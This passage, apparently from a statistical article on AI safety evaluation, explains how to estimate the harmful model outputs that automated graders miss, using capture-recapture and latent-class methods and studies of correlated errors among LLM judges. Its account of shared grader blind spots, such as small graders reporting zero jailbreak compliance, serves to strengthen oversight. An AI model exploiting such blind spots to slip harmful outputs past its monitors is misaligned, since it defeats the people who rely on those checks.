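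Knowing the size of the unflagged group also makes it possible to fit a latent-class model, which in principle needs no human confirmation. The model assumes that every output belongs to a hidden class, harmful or harmless, and that graders err independently within each class. The standard fitting procedure, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, uses the graders' error rates to estimate how likely each output is to be harmful, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

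Three graders produce eight patterns of verdicts. The eight counts add up to a known total, so only seven are independent. The model has seven unknowns: the share of harmful outputs, three detection probabilities and three false-flag rates. Two graders give only three independent counts, too few to estimate the five unknowns. If people confirm the flags, the two false-flag rates drop out, and solving for the remaining three unknowns gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate again.

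Adding a third grader with the same abilities to the example shows how badly a latent-class model can go wrong. The three graders together catch 74 distinct harmful outputs and raise no false flags. Fitted to the average counts, the model estimates that only 58 outputs are harmful, that each grader catches 76% of them, and that each wrongly flags about one harmless output in 1,800. These estimates reproduce all eight counts exactly. The model has only two classes, so it groups most of the subtle harmful outputs with the harmless ones and counts the flags on them as mistakes. Checking the flags would reveal the error, because it would confirm 74 harmful outputs, more than the estimated 58.

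A tester who only wants to rank models needs weaker assumptions. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that for two-level verdicts, such as harmful and harmless, a grader's totals can rank models correctly even when the true rates can't be recovered. The grader must have the same error rates for every model and be more likely to flag a harmful output than a harmless one.

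It is a strong assumption that graders have the same error rate for every model. Suppose a second model produces 80 harmful outputs, all of them blatant. Each grader catches 64 of these, compared with 50 of the first model's 100, so the second model looks worse. The overlap estimates are 80 for the second model and 73.5 for the first. The gap is smaller, but the second model still looks worse even though it produced fewer harmful outputs.

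### From a count to a failure rate

The estimate of 73.5 applies to these 10,000 outputs. Claims in safety reports are usually about the model itself, and another 10,000 outputs from the same model would include a somewhat different number of harmful ones. An estimate of the model's rate of harmful outputs is therefore more uncertain than an estimate of the count in this sample.

Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, treat the number of defects per item as a Poisson variable, the usual model for events that happen independently at a constant average rate. Two inspectors then find each defect with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Under these assumptions, the overlap estimate of the rate has approximately

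variance = rate ÷ number of items × [1 + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ÷ (p₁p₂)]

The 1 in the brackets accounts for chance variation in the number of defects in the sample, and the other term accounts for chance variation in which defects the inspectors find. In the example, the overlap implies that each grader catches 68% of the harmful outputs, so the second term is only 0.22 and most of the uncertainty comes from the sample of outputs. The standard error is about 4 outputs for the count but equivalent to 9.5 outputs for the rate, and the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.55% to 0.92%.

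The lower end is below the 0.66% already found, which is possible because the sample may contain more harmful outputs than the model usually produces. The upper end is below the true rate of 1.0% because the formula accounts for chance but not for subtle outputs that both graders tend to miss.

Gadrich and Katriel's main result is for inspectors who report how many defects each item has without saying which ones. Two graders might do this if they counted harmful statements in long conversations. A conversation with many harmful statements gives both graders more to find, so their counts rise and fall together, and the covariance of the counts estimates the average number of statements that both found. It takes the place of the overlap:

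rate = (A's mean count × B's mean count) ÷ covariance of the counts

The covariance method saves the work of matching statements but is much less precise. For 100 items with an average of ten defects each, and inspectors who find 40% and 70% of them, Gadrich and Katriel's simulation gave a standard deviation of 2.54 defects per item in the estimate. Matched lists would reduce this to about 0.4, according to the variance formula above. The covariance method also depends much more on the Poisson assumption. If harmful statements cluster in a few conversations, the covariance is larger and the estimated rate is too low, even if the graders are independent.

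### Whether model graders miss the same things

All of these calculations depend on how far graders' errors coincide. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The main test used 1,000 language-inference items, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

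For each pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors across the items. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

effective votes = judges ÷ [1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation] = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With that average correlation, a panel of any size could have at most 2.6 effective votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time. Two other inference datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes, and a test in which models chose the better of two responses gave 1.99. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

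Kohli also simulated independent judges with the same error rates as the real panel, allowing those rates to vary with how much the human annotators disagreed about an item. A majority vote of these simulated judges would have been right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel. Human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. Some of the rest could come from items that people find easy and every model finds hard, which Kohli's method would count as dependence. The overlap estimate would be too low whether the cause was dependence between the judges or items that were hard for all of them.

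On the main dataset, the Dawid–Skene procedure, which fits a latent-class model, was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote.

The number of effective votes does not transfer directly to harmful outputs, because it covers every kind of error, whereas the missed count depends only on harmful outputs that graders pass. Some of the shared "errors" may also be defensible, since the majority label for an ambiguous sentence may be one of several reasonable answers. But the 179 items on which at least 80% of the annotators agreed still gave only 2.67 effective votes. Newer models may give a different result, possibly a worse one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that question difficulty explained little of the trend.

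An earlier experiment from NTQR, a software package for evaluating graders without an answer key, seemed to show the opposite. Three models from different vendors checked 281 arithmetic solutions written by a fourth model, and 237 of the solutions were wrong. NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs* reports "pair correlations" of about 1% at most and concludes that choosing different vendors had made the graders' errors nearly independent.

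Those figures are actually covariances. Dividing by the graders' standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.12 between Mistral Large and GPT-4-Turbo on the wrong solutions. That still sounds small, but it is the highest correlation their detection rates allow. Mistral caught 26 wrong solutions, and GPT-4-Turbo caught all of those and 185 more. Treating the wrong solutions as failures and leaving out false flags gives the following estimates:

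| Pair | Caught by each | Caught by both | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro and Mistral Large | 21 and 26 | 2 | 228 | 192 |
| Gemini Pro and GPT-4-Turbo | 21 and 211 | 18 | 32 | 23 |
| Mistral Large and GPT-4-Turbo | 26 and 211 | 26 | 0 | 26 |

The two pairs that include Gemini give some support to NTQR's conclusion, although one of those pairs rests on only two matches. The estimate for the third pair is that nothing is missing. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't by itself make the estimate safe, particularly when one grader catches very little. A tester should also check how close the correlation is to its maximum.

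NTQR's own latent-class calculation gave 77.6% as the share of wrong solutions, but the true share was 84.3%. It also implied that Mistral had judged 103.6% of the correct solutions correctly. NTQR treats such impossible values as a useful warning that the graders are not independent. The warning is unreliable, because the latent-class estimate of 58 harmful outputs came with plausible error rates.

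### How much a different model family helps

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a task closer to grading, in which two models judge the same fixed claims. They tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets and counted how often both accepted a false claim. For graders that pass harmful outputs, the same formula is

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + correlation × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

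where m₁ and m₂ are the shares that each grader misses. If each misses half of the harmful outputs and the correlation is 0.36, both miss 0.25 + 0.36 × 0.25, or 34%, as in the example.

Gorbett and colleagues tested probes, simple classifiers that label a claim true or false from a model's internal activations. The average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families, but the share of false claims that both probes labeled true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family. The researchers call the benefit of mixing families "largely illusory".

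That verdict concerns the number of errors that get past both models. The effect on an overlap estimate is larger. Here two graders each catch half of 100 harmful outputs, and their misses have correlations that the two studies measured on other tasks:

| Correlation | Where it was measured | Missed by both | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere; independent graders | 25 | 25 |
| 0.26 | Different families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 31.5 | 10.9 |
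| 0.36 | Same family (Gorbett and colleagues) | 34 | 7.5 |
| 0.60 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Kohli) | 40 | 2.5 |

When the value drops from 0.36 to 0.26, the number of harmful outputs that every grader missed falls by 7%, while the estimate of that number rises by more than 40%. The estimate is still only about a third of the true number.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without using an answer key or assuming independence. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they have both accepted the same false claim. A tester could ask two graders, in separate sessions, whether an output is harmful and whether it is safe, then count the outputs for which both graders answer yes to both questions. Each of these outputs proves a shared error, but the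 count would miss the most worrying case, in which both graders consistently judge a harmful output safe. Graders that rarely contradict themselves can therefore share many errors and still have a count near zero.

### Evidence from graders of harmful outputs

Data on harm graders are thinner, but one pair of graders has published enough for an overlap estimate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) collected 25 answers from a small Qwen model to each of 313 harmful requests, first with a prompt telling the model to be safe and then without one. Two automated graders marked each set of 7,825 answers. The number that both flagged follows from their totals and their rate of agreement:

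| | With the safety prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the binary safety grader | 46 | 485 |
| Flagged by the StrongREJECT grader | 102 | 466 |
| Flagged by both | 29 | 312 |
| Flagged by at least one | 119 | 639 |
| Lincoln–Petersen estimate | 162 | 724 |
| Estimate as a share of all answers | 2.1% | 9.3% |

With the safety prompt, the graders gave the same verdict on 98.85% of the answers, but almost all the answers were harmless. Of the 119 answers that at least one grader flagged, both flagged only a quarter.

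Nobody confirmed these flags, so the estimate of 162 could be far too high. If the 29 shared flags were all correct and half of the others were false, the estimate would be 85. The graders may also have been looking for slightly different things, since the binary grader counted every answer except a refusal as a failure. All 46 of the binary grader's flags came from just six of the 313 requests. For sampling error, they are much closer to six independent failures than to 46, so an interval based on the Poisson formula would be too narrow.

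Other studies show that graders have difficulty with the same kinds of harm. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested models that screen text for policy violations. In its social media section, the models caught 47.9% of the unsafe content on average, about the same as the graders in the example. For Instagram's policies, the average F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were better at recognising violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. If each category had enough harmful outputs, a tester could limit the undercount by estimating each one separately, as the Bell Labs researchers did for classes of defect.

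Some blind spots affect a whole size class of models. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) examined graders that decide whether a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, had worked. Every 7-to-9-billion-parameter grader it tested under-reported compliance with harmful requests. On one set of responses, the reported compliance rate was 0.0%, although larger models and people found many compliant answers, which the small graders had labelled as evasions. If two graders both flag nothing, the Chapman estimate of the total number of harmful outputs is zero. The study recommends publishing how many outputs received each label, which makes it easy to spot a label that a grader never uses.

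Graders' verdicts can be correlated even when their errors are not. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found moderate positive correlations between the verdicts of all its safety judges. Two perfect graders would have a correlation of 1, because both would flag every harmful output and nothing else. An overlap estimate depends on the correlation among the harmful outputs alone, which testers can measure only on a batch where people have already found the harmful ones.

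### Choosing the second grader

A second model from the same family is convenient but likely to add the least, though Kohli found only a small difference, with average error correlations of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families, and a panel of the best model from each family had fewer effective votes than the full panel of nine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Vendors' names are a poor guide to whether two models miss the same outputs, so a tester has to measure how often a particular pair does.

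A grader with a different design may not be independent either, if it reads the same text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 84 confident errors by a cheaper type of grader with three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would be expected by chance. One possible reason is that the grading criteria clearly supported an answer that differed from the official label, in which case some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the labels.

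Adding people changes the panel more. Kohli estimated that human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the inference tasks, about twice as many as the models. People also caught the compliant answers that small graders had missed. However, people and models can find the same outputs hard to grade. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that both automated judges and trained annotators find responses to jailbreak prompts harder to assess than responses to ordinary prompts.

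The main obstacle is the amount a person would have to read. A random 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs would contain about ten harmful ones. A person as good as the example's graders would flag only three or four that the model also flagged, too few for a useful estimate.

Human labels may do more good as a way to measure a grader's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from medical testing:

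true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection probability − false-flag rate)

One grader in the example flags 0.50% of the outputs, raises no false flags and catches half of the harmful ones, so the corrected rate is 1.0%. This correction doesn't require a second grader or any overlap. Lee and colleagues' interval also includes the uncertainty in the measured error rates.

The detection probability has to be measured on harmful outputs with the same mix of blatant and subtle cases as the ones being counted. If 70% of the labelled harmful outputs were blatant instead of 50%, the measured detection probability would be 62% and the corrected rate 0.81%. Planted defects cause the same kind of error when they are easier to find than real ones.

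When failures are rare, a small error in the estimated false-flag rate can make the corrected failure rate unreliable. MLCommons chose an ensemble of graders that judged 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, a mistake of one percentage point in the false-flag rate moves the corrected rate by 2.2 points, more than twice the true rate in the example. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that measuring a small false-flag rate precisely takes many human-checked harmless items. Having people confirm every flag avoids this problem, but researchers still have to estimate the probability that the graders detect a failure.

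AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, compares ways to combine the verdicts of 14 judges that tended to accept invalid outputs. A majority vote reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting an output whenever at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8%, and a correction based on human labels for five sets of outputs reduced it to 1.2%. For capture–recapture, testers should keep each judge's separate verdicts, because a majority vote discards flags raised by only a minority of judges and doesn't record which judges flagged the same outputs.

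When the model being tested is an agent, the second reviewer can check what happened instead of reading the transcript. This made the estimate accurate in Theodoro's log experiment, but not for Setia and colleagues' transcript and system judges. The correlation between their findings was 0.26, the same as Gorbett and colleagues' average for different model families, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

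Checks of real effects can also be wrong. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared language-model judges with software tests of AI-written code. Another model reviewed 175 pieces of code that had failed the tests but that at least two judges had accepted. It disagreed with the test result in 41 cases, though it may have been wrong in some of them. Harmful text, such as instructions for making a weapon, usually has no effect that testers can inspect, so they have to rely on graders who read the text.

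### What safety evaluations report

No published safety evaluation appears to use the overlap between graders' findings to estimate how many harmful outputs they all missed. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), evaluations of frontier models usually sample outputs, label each one and count the failures. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* also publishes its graders' error rates and warns readers not to treat its unsafe-response rates as precise. It relies mainly on comparing systems scored by the same graders, which removes part of the error, but it acknowledges that the error may differ between systems.

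Other evaluations use a second grader only to check the first. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used a Claude model to grade every response and a GPT model to regrade 250 of them, and a person labelled 185 without seeing Claude's verdicts. The person and Claude agreed closely on which responses were unsafe, with a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is reassuring about the responses that either of them flagged, but it doesn't show how many harmful responses both missed. The same paired labels could have supplied the counts for an overlap estimate of that number.

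The closest attempt is the label-error project mentioned earlier, a 2026 code repository by Parit Kansal that Theodoro cites. It used language models as judges, and its intervals were too wide to improve on a raw count.

The example of 10,000 outputs has the same difficulty. Assuming independence gives a 95% interval of 68 to 88 harmful outputs, which excludes the true number of 100. The earlier range of 68 to 147, for odds ratios from 1 to 4.5, includes 100, but it means the panel could have missed anywhere from 2 to 81 harmful outputs.
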